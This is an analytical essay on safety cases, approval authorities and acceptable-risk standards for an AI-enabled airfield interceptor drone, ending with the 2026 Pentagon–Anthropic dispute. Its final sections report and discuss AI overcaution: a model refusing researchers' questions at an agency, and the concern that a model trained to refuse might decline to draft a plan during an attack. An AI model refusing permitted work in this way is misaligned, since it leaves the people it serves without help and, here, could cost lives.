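> The interceptor is acceptably safe to defend the airfield against attack drones. "Acceptably safe" means that it wrongly engages a crewed aircraft in at most 1 in 1,000,000 encounters, does not leave its area with a live warhead, and does not fire after its order has lapsed. The claim covers one airfield, orders of up to one hour inside a 4-by-4-kilometre square, a listed range of weather and light, and one frozen version of the classifier. It does not cover times when the gliding club is flying.

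The team then divides the top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support, and notes beside each one what the evidence leaves open.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assurance deficit |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found all serious hazards | Hazard analysis, reviewed by pilots and air traffic controllers | Nobody can show that such a list is complete |
| The interceptor stays in its area while armed | Calculation of the turning margin, analysis of the monitor's code, flights in wind | An enemy may falsify the satellite position |
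| It does not fire after the order has lapsed | Clock tests, a firing circuit that loses power at the expiry time | Somebody may enter the wrong time |
| The classifier labels a crewed aircraft as a drone in at most 1 encounter in 100 | 900 recorded encounters without an error | For head-on light aircraft, the recordings support only 3 in 100; for new enemy deceptions, they support no figure |
| The interlocks fail to block the warhead in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | Code analysis, 29,956 trials without a failure | Some aircraft have no transponder and a weak radar echo |
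| The classifier and the interlocks fail independently | Search for common causes | A visiting glider may defeat both |

The team can close some deficits with more evidence. For example, another 200 error-free recordings of head-on light aircraft would bring that figure down to 1 in 100. The team can also narrow the claim, as it did by excluding the gliding club's flying hours from the context. The remaining deficits, which always include deceptions the enemy has not invented yet, go to the person who accepts the risk.

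A safety case can mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in response.

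Reviewers also lack a common standard for judging assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying AI in machinery, raises the problem of finding objective criteria for accepting a case, so that ideally any two auditors would reach the same verdict. Auditors would also need to know both safety engineering and data science, and few people do.

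### What the interlocks do for the argument

The interlocks let the argument rest less on the classifier, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent sure that the classifier errs in at most 1 encounter in 100. They make the harsh assumption that, if this claim is false, the classifier is always wrong. With *p* as the claimed error rate and *d* as the doubt about the claim, the rate they should expect is

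(1 − *d*)*p* + *d* = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109

Nearly all of this comes from the doubt rather than the claimed rate. The same formula applies to the interlocks, and if the two doubts are independent, the assessors can multiply the results.

| Doubt about the classifier | Doubt about the interlocks | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No interlocks fitted | 1 in 9 encounters |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 900 |
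| None | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 46,000 |
| None | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Removing all doubt about the classifier would improve the result of 1 in 900 by a factor of 11, while reducing the doubt about the interlocks from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would improve it by a factor of 50. Engineers also have a better chance of reducing the doubt about the interlocks, because an independent reviewer can read their code.

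The table also shows that the interceptor reaches 1 in 1,000,000 only if there is no doubt about either claim, and no honest assessor could say there is none. An official who signs for that figure is therefore also accepting some doubt about the claims, and the safety case should state how much.

### Risk acceptance in the United States

American programmes require more senior officials to accept higher risks. Under the acquisition rules that accompany MIL-STD-882E, the programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the service's head of acquisition. The future users' representative must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

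The control category that engineers choose for software early on can determine who must accept the risk. Leaving out required safety work counts as a High risk for a classifier that acts alone, so the decision goes to the top of the service. For the language-model assistant, the same omission counts only as a Medium risk, which the programme manager could accept despite also being responsible for the schedule and budget.

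Safety boards in the armed services provide a check from outside the programme. The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a rocket fired by accident on the carrier Forrestal in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. A panel of software specialists supports the board. The Air Force and the Army have their own boards, and the services can review a shared weapon through a joint process. The boards examine the hazard analyses and advise on whether the weapon is ready, but the officials above still accept the risk.

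### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense also requires three of its most senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the fielding decision.

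Whether the interceptor needs this review depends on how people use it. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a general class or model of aircraft does not. An order to attack "any attack drone inside the square before 03:00" names a class, so the interceptor that carries it out is autonomous.

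The interceptor may still be exempt, because the directive waives the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects and not people. The airfield fits this description well. But "operator-supervised" means that people can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and they can't do that once the radio link is lost. The interceptor probably stays within the exemption if it returns to base after five seconds without contact. If the commander wants it to carry on alone for two minutes, a strict reader would send it to the three officials for review. The exemption also ends if a commander takes interceptors from the airfield to hunt drones over enemy territory.

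A programme that claims an exemption must document the reason before development and again before fielding. It must still follow the directive's rules on testing and legal review, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

For weapons that do need the review, the fielding decision covers much of the ground of a safety case. The officials have to verify that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
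- safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place
- somebody will monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the use of the weapon
- tests took place under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- operators have suitable training and a display they can understand
- lawyers have completed their review

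If the military need is urgent, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the separate testing rules or the armed services' duty to have lawyers review each weapon.

Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report saying that no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the 2012 edition. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. If few weapons reach the review, the exemptions may cover nearly everything the services wanted to build, or programmes may have avoided designs that would have triggered it.

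The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new edition that President Trump ordered in June 2026, so the January 2023 edition still seems to apply. An earlier change moved some authority. The Department of Defense's chief AI office, which is tasked with issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, with the stated aim of driving the adoption of AI. That under secretary also votes on whether to develop an autonomous weapon, so the same official now oversees the people who write the guidance for testing it.

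### Adaptive enemies and the lawyers

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive enemy changes its methods after seeing how the weapon reacts, so testers can't meet this requirement with a failure rate from a fixed set of trials. They can report which deceptions they tried, how much effort each took, and what the interceptor did when one succeeded. The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits what they must test, but somebody has to decide what an enemy could practicably do, and that judgment may be out of date within a month.

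The directive partly makes up for this by requiring tests, before fielding, to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly with new data. If an enemy's new paint scheme defeats the interceptor on Monday and a retrained classifier arrives on Friday, the airfield is exposed for four nights instead of a whole season. The benefit depends on the retrained classifier being safe, and a four-day update leaves little time to check that.

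Lawyers must complete a full review before a weapon is fielded and, if it needs the senior review, a preliminary one before formal development. They ask whether the weapon is consistent with American and international law, particularly the law of war. The duty covers modifications as well as new weapons. Lawyers depend on the engineers for much of their answer, because they cannot judge whether the interceptor can distinguish attack drones from civilian aircraft without knowing how often it fails to, in what light, and against which aircraft. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out such reviews.

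### The British route

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sorts decisions by ethical risk, a rating that combines the severity and likelihood of harm. Ethical risk here includes physical harm and unreliable behaviour as well as matters such as discrimination.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
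| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The service or organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons such as the interceptor. Its central AI policy unit must see these projects when their risk has to be owned at the top of the department.

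Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. That is reasonable for deciding whether to field the interceptor, but less so for choosing who makes that decision. A team that overrates its interlocks will calculate a low residual risk and may send the case to its own organisation, where fewer outsiders will question the interlocks. A cautious reviewer would also ask what the rating would be if the interlocks failed.

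Each service and large organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. Every year, the organisation's board sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When an AI component passes from developers to a unit, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk.

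In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence also forbids teams from using AI where the "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process itself falls short, is too great. It lists imprecise requirements, lost traceability, excessive complexity and unpredictable behaviour as sources of this risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, teams must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. For AI that supports risky decisions, such as the assistant at the airfield, the ministry recommends, but does not require, that a subject expert make additional checks on the output.

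The ministry described the policy in its cover note as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, 2026) examines the difficulties of applying it. The paper's abstract, which appears in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, reports eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. This difficulty arose in the interceptor's safety case, since a team can follow every instruction and still not know how many recorded encounters are enough. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK's Defence AI Centre has since published a practical handbook for practitioners (2026), organised around the stages of an AI system's life.

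### What the air regulator asks for

The interceptor flies, so it also comes under Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) gives guidance on AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The guidance applies to the learned controller, and arguably to the classifier too, since the interceptor steers towards whatever the classifier labels a drone.

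The notice recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality data sets and then keep it fixed within a defined operating domain. Designers should make the AI component less critical where they can, for instance by adding safety monitors developed by traditional methods. A model that adjusts itself in flight would probably leave an assurance deficit, which the team might have to offset with manual overrides, "kill" switches or limits on use.

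The regulator accepts that nobody can test an AI component in all foreseeable operating conditions, and notes that the same is true of complex conventional software. It concludes that testing cannot replace a sound development process. The safety case should state that the component may behave anomalously, and the team should keep looking for evidence against its own claims after the aircraft enters service.

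Developers of a certified aircraft must agree their approach to AI with the regulator through a formal review item. For smaller drones, the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk to life, the technology and the intended use. The regulator advises developers to contact it early. Its list of useful guidance includes AMLAS, EASA's papers and the unfinished SAE and EUROCAE standard, so British teams are already borrowing from civil methods.

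If an AI component replaces people or older software, the notice suggests that "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance may be an appropriate target. In a weapon, however, an overall comparison can hide poor performance in a condition that the enemy can exploit. Suppose the interceptor replaces a gun crew that would wrongly fire on 1 crewed aircraft in 2,000, whatever the light. The interceptor makes this mistake once in 10,000 encounters in ordinary light and once in 200 against a low sun, which applies to 2 per cent of encounters. Its overall error rate is about 1 in 5,000, so it meets the target. But if the enemy attacks only at sunset, the interceptor makes the mistake ten times as often as the gun crew. A weapon programme should therefore show equivalence separately in each condition that the enemy can choose.

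### NATO and the European Defence Agency

Neither NATO nor the European Defence Agency, which helps EU members develop military equipment jointly, decides whether a national weapon may enter service. Their work matters mainly because allies want to use one another's systems without repeating every test. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, and the ministry planned to draw on that standard. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in May 2025. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so the agency can't rely on it for binding rules. For now, a British unit that received an American interceptor would still need a British statement of ethical assurance for it.

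### What auditors found in ten Pentagon projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its policies on responsible AI. It surveyed ten of the department's components about ten selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

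Most of the ten respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and some projects were still at an early stage. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their project in operations, though this may only mean that they had checked for risks. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

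The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so a sample of ten gives only a rough idea of the whole. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share between 7 and 65 per cent. The answers are still a warning, because the senior reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to confirm before fielding that a monitoring regime exists. Most of the ten projects may never need that review, and for those the tenets are a weaker requirement. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's work, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

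Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway were incomplete. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pathway and takes its definition of "robust AI" from that document. The three senior officials may therefore have to check the interceptor against a plan that the department has only partly carried out.

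The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's reorganisation.

### Is a retrained model a new weapon?

Every approval described so far applies to a particular version of the interceptor, and new enemy drones will soon make that version outdated. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. JSP 936 sets no such threshold for testing and requires teams to test a retrained model for both its old and its new behaviour, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one ability while learning another.

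| Change | New American senior review, for a weapon subject to it | What JSP 936 requires |
|---|---|---|
| The same model runs on a new processor | Unlikely | Evidence that it still performs satisfactorily |
| Developers retrain the classifier on pictures of a new enemy drone | Open to argument | Tests of old and new behaviour |
| The unit moves from northern Germany to the Gulf | Likely, if conditions differ substantially | Evidence for the new conditions, and a fresh look at who controls the weapon and who is accountable |
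| The commander adds crewed helicopters to the targets | Yes | All of these tests, and a new ethical risk assessment |

Retraining will be the most common case. Military pressure favours treating it as routine, especially since the defence secretary told commanders, in a counter-drone memorandum of September 2026, to weigh the risk of delay. If a programme may skip a second weapon-safety review unless the weapon has undergone a "material change", its manager could argue that retraining does not qualify, because the interceptor drone, the program code and the layers of the network are the same and only the numbers in one file are different. If each new set of numbers had to wait six months for a board's review, the interceptor would always be prepared for the previous season's drones rather than the current ones.

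A safety engineer would answer that the weights determine everything the classifier does, including how it labels aircraft that have nothing to do with the new drone. The engineer has the better argument about the classifier, but the board doesn't necessarily have to repeat the whole review. The safety case shows which claims depend on the weights. These include the classifier's error rate and the claim that it fails independently of the interlocks, but not the claims about the area, the expiry time and the interlocks themselves, provided that the update doesn't change their software. The board could accept a shorter review of only the affected claims, which is another advantage of putting the protection outside the network.

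Developers and the board could also agree beforehand which updates qualify for the short route. American medical-device regulators already allow this. A manufacturer can submit a plan stating what it will change in a learned component and how it will test each change, and updates within the plan then need no new approval. For the interceptor, a plan might allow more training pictures of attack drones but no new target types, and require every update to pass the full set of recorded encounters.

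Frequent updates weaken even a good test, however. Suppose developers produce 24 versions of the classifier over six years, each of which errs in 1 encounter in 100, and test each on 300 fresh encounters. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without an error, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The board should therefore count the failed versions too, and ask for a longer test if many have failed.

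Updates to the language-model assistant may come from outside the programme. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems depend on models and data sets from further up the supply chain. If the assistant runs on a commercial model, the supplier may replace that model for reasons unrelated to the airfield. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists "evidence currency", meaning whether test results still describe the system in use, among the assumptions that agentic systems call into question.

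A contract can help by fixing the version and requiring notice to the unit before any change. This may be hard for British buyers, because CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the UK has no separate route for buying software or AI, so AI projects inherit assumptions made for hardware. The assistant's design helps more. If ordinary software copies the area, expiry time and target type from the standing order, a new model cannot alter them, and the programme only has to repeat the tests of what the model still writes.

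## How safe is safe enough?

The interceptor's safety case allows one wrong engagement in a million encounters, and nobody has yet had to justify that number. British and American rules name the officials who must accept a risk, but they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They can set an absolute limit on the failure rate, ask whether the developers have done everything reasonable to reduce the risk, or compare the weapon with what it replaces.

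### Three yardsticks, three verdicts

Civil aviation has the best-known absolute limit, one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. Regulators set it by comparison with a risk that passengers already accepted, the existing accident rate. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million hours among an assumed 100 kinds of dangerous failure.

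British safety law instead requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed under an unsupported roof, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British military aviation applies the same test.

The comparative yardstick requires the interceptor to do no worse than the gun crew it replaces. In the earlier example, that crew would wrongly fire on 1 crewed aircraft in 2,000.

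Suppose tests and analysis put the interceptor's rate at 1 wrong engagement in 50,000 encounters, setting aside the uncertainty in that figure. The airfield expects 1,000 encounters with crewed aircraft a year for ten years, with an average of ten people on board. The interceptors would kill about two people over the ten years (10,000 × 1/50,000 × 10).

The developers could add a receiver for the collision-warning beacons that many gliders carry. Fitting it to the whole stock of interceptors would cost £400,000 and remove 80 per cent of the risk, saving 1.6 lives. At £2 million per life, close to the figure that British transport planners use, those lives are worth £3.2 million, so the developers have to fit the receiver. A new radar for £60 million might halve the remaining risk, saving 0.2 lives, worth £400,000. The developers may leave the radar out because it would cost 150 times its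 benefit.

| Yardstick | Without the receiver (1 in 50,000) | With the receiver (1 in 250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | Fails, 20 times too high | Fails, 4 times too high |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails, because a cheap precaution is missing | Passes |
| No worse than the gun crew | Passes, 25 times better | Passes, 125 times better |

A system can also meet the absolute limit and still fail the ALARP test. At 1 in 2,000,000, the interceptors would be expected to cause 0.05 deaths in ten years, valued at £100,000. If a £10,000 software change would remove most of that risk, the developers still have to make it.

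Each yardstick has a weakness. An absolute limit can rule out a weapon that would save lives. ALARP permits a high risk if every way of reducing it is expensive, so British regulators also set a ceiling, normally a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public. A comparison doesn't account for how much the new weapon will be used. If interceptors are so cheap that armed forces put them at 50 times as many airfields as the guns, they will cause twice as many deaths even if their rate is 25 times lower.

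### What would the crew have done?

The gun crew's rate of 1 in 2,000 is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. Investigators study wrong shootdowns closely, but nobody records how often a crew looks at a friendly aircraft and correctly holds fire.

The 2003 Patriot campaign is one of the few cases with usable totals. There were two wrong shootdowns in about 41,000 coalition sorties, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. If every sortie counted as an encounter, an interceptor with a rate of 1 in 50,000 could be anywhere from more than three times worse than the Patriot crews to almost nine times better. But only some of the sorties came within a battery's reach, so the rate per encounter was higher, by an unknown factor. The rate also reflects the Patriot's software as well as its crews' decisions, because the software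 had classified one of the two aircraft, a Tornado, as a missile before the crew decided to fire.

A programme could create its own baseline by showing gun crews the same 900 recorded encounters it uses to test the classifier. This would reveal a high crew error rate, such as 1 encounter in 50, but 900 encounters are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000. Crews who know that nobody will die may also decide differently from crews under attack. For rare errors, showing that a classifier is no worse than the crew is therefore about as hard as showing that it meets an absolute error rate.

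### When every copy makes the same mistake

A gunner who misreads a silhouette endangers the aircraft near one gun, but a weakness in a classifier affects every interceptor that uses it. Suppose a country installs identical interceptors at 100 airfields, each with 1,000 encounters a year. If one encounter in 50,000 leads to a wrong engagement, the country should expect two wrong engagements a year.

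If the errors are independent and average two a year, the chance of ten or more in one year is about 1 in 21,000. But they could all come from a single weakness, such as a new airline's paint scheme, that appears in one year out of 50 and causes 100 wrong engagements before anyone grounds the fleet. The average would still be two a year, but the chance of ten or more in one year would be 1 in 50.

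A small correlation is enough to matter. For *n* encounters with error rate *p* and correlation *ρ* between the outcomes of any two, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100,000 encounters and a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 errors a year to about 14.

Whether that is worse than the same number of scattered errors depends on the consequences. It makes no difference to the victims' families, but a hundred aircraft shot down in a week could close a country's airspace or draw another state into the war. An enemy also gains more from a shared weakness, because one successful deception works at every airfield.

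However, one correction can reach every interceptor, while a lesson that one gun crew learns has to reach the others through training. Human errors are also partly correlated. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similar training and the same software, and the second shootdown came ten days after the first.

None of the three yardsticks accounts for this if it uses only an average rate. Arming only six interceptors a night limits the harm at one airfield, but 100 airfields could still make 600 wrong engagements in a night. The programme could install each update at five airfields first, so that a fault in the update could cause at most 30 wrong engagements in a night. It could also ground the whole fleet after the first wrong engagement. The safety case for a fleet should therefore limit the number of wrong engagements on the worst night as well as the average rate.

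### The case for stopping

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, is among the strictest critics of military AI. The institute's introductory post on AI in weapons argues that an assessor can evaluate such systems only for a specific use, in a specific setting and against a threshold. A general-purpose model comes with none of these. For instance, a language model's score on a law exam is not evidence that it copies expiry times correctly.

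The AI Now Institute also objects that companies do not disclose what they trained their models on. Testers of the interceptor's classifier can make sure that no aircraft in the verification set appears in the training data, but testers of an assistant built on a commercial model cannot do the same for their sample orders. If the model was trained on similar orders, it may do better in the test than in service. Military secrecy then hides how the system performs in use. The institute concludes that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evaluation can provide sufficient assurance.

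Two longer papers develop the argument. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack the military systems that use them, and that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from such models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, argues that societies settled over decades how much risk to accept from nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, whereas AI companies now set their own safety thresholds and cite an arms race to justify lower ones. The paper argues that military AI should meet the established thresholds.

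These objections do not apply equally to the interceptor's two AI components. The classifier has one task, a stated operating domain, training data that reviewers can inspect and a numerical limit, so it meets the institute's conditions for an evaluation, whether or not it would pass. If the assistant runs on a commercial model, it fails most of these conditions, though restricting it to a narrow task helps.

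A moratorium on all military AI is therefore broader than the argument supports. It also has a drawback that the introductory post does not consider, which is that an airfield without interceptors still has to defend itself, perhaps with a gun crew whose error rate nobody knows. The argument is much stronger for general-purpose models that choose or approve targets, because nobody has published the required evidence for them.

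*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. It calls for statistical tests of each model under the conditions of a particular mission, and for approval for specific uses only. It treats Directive 3000.09 as already requiring this, so programmes would need to apply the directive rather than stop.

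### Speed as policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the opposite view from the institute in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release.

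Some tests take longer than the 30-day target allows. In the earlier example, measuring how often officers miss the assistant's errors took 290 nights. If the supplier released a new model every three months, the unit would change models three times before that test ended.

Hegseth based his case on a race with adversaries. He did not mention lives lost through delay or Directive 3000.09. The directive is departmental policy, not a statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

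Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive in 2023, also defends military autonomy, but for different reasons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, he said that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A radar-seeking missile from that era attacks whatever radar it finds, even one on a school roof, and nobody can recall it. Horowitz considers an autonomous weapon ready when it is "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". He expects commanders to insist on this standard because their own lives depend on weapons that work.

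Horowitz's confidence depends on the Pentagon following its rules, but Hegseth treated testing as a possible obstacle. Horowitz also pointed out that the duty to keep people responsible for the use of force comes from the law and separate policy, and that it applies to a bow and arrow as much as to an autonomous weapon.

The incentive he describes works best for failures that users notice. If the interceptors miss attack drones, the airfield's crew will know by morning. But at 1,000 encounters a year, a wrong-engagement rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce about one wrong engagement in 50 years, and the victims might be strangers. The Patriot's users at Dhahran had every reason to want an accurate clock but did not know theirs was drifting. Existing rules also protect people only where programmes follow them. GAO reviewed ten Pentagon AI projects and found that staff on three did not know whether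 anyone would monitor the projects after deployment.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same memorandum Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude American defence agencies had used since 2024, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive defended the second in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Anthropic later said that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians.

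Amodei applied the comparative yardstick by measuring the models against trained troops, but he gave no error rate for either. High success rates for prompt manipulation support his caution about language models. Horowitz shared that caution, telling Schneider that Anthropic was "probably correct" about the models' limits, but he called the dispute needless because the Pentagon was not putting such models in autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

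The Pentagon's documents concern the supplier's power over the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes the main ones. On 27 February Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordered the department to label it a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a 2 March memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

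These are three different powers, and they affect predictability differently:

- **Changing a model in service.** The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it.
- **Restricting use by contract.** The user knows the limit in advance, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on the department's systems. An airfield that depended on a telephone call for an exception would still have a serious problem during a five-minute attack.
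- **Training a model to refuse.** This takes effect without anyone's intervention. If the assistant declines to draft a plan while attack drones approach, the interceptors may stay on the ground.

Testers can measure refusals in any supplier's model by giving it thousands of realistic requests. The district court noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's worries about hidden biases and manipulation are therefore reasons for caution about using any such model in a weapon. This makes his memorandum closer to Amodei's position than either side acknowledged.

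The courts have split over the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the label was unlawful under one statute and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second label under a different statute, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim about manipulation after deployment, but the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they also relied on cases in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted that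 a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. They read the statute as not requiring a hostile motive. The district court had found that those refusals came from a general commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). That day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (relayed in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He described broader restrictions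 than the two in the district court's account.

### What urgency changes

The claim that delay causes deaths is strongest when quantified. Suppose the interceptors would prevent attack drones from killing 12 people a year at the airfield. With 1,000 encounters a year and ten people in each crewed aircraft, the interceptors would kill more people than they saved only if they erred in more than about 1 encounter in 830. At the estimated error rate of 1 in 50,000, they would kill an average of one person every five years. Requiring a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 before fielding them would therefore cause far more deaths than it prevented.

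But this reasoning depends on the estimated rate. If the true rate were 1 in 500, the interceptors would kill 20 people a year and save 12. An official who invokes urgency therefore still needs evidence that the rate is below 1 in 830, which takes about 2,500 failure-free encounters, or 125 test days. War changes the rate that the official needs to demonstrate, but not the amount of testing needed to demonstrate a given rate.

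Urgency can also justify accepting more doubt. At 80 per cent confidence instead of 95, about 1,340 encounters are enough, and testing takes 67 days instead of 125. With 250 test days in a year, the interceptors enter service about 12 weeks sooner. That saves about three lives at the airfield (12 lives a year × 58/250 of a year), but it increases the chance of fielding a weapon that does more harm than good. The person who signs should state that choice openly and not describe the shorter test as equivalent.

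The calculation also gives every life equal weight. The 12 people saved each year are mostly soldiers on the base, while the people in a wrongly engaged aircraft may be an ambulance crew and a patient who never agreed to the trade-off. The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a commander cannot simply offset civilian deaths against soldiers' lives saved.

The commander also has intermediate options between fielding the interceptors everywhere and waiting. The unit could use them immediately in airspace closed to crewed aircraft. Elsewhere, it could fly them with locked warheads during real attacks and record what the classifier would have done. These flights would supply encounters under combat conditions, but they would not stop any attack drones, and someone would have to identify each aircraft afterwards.
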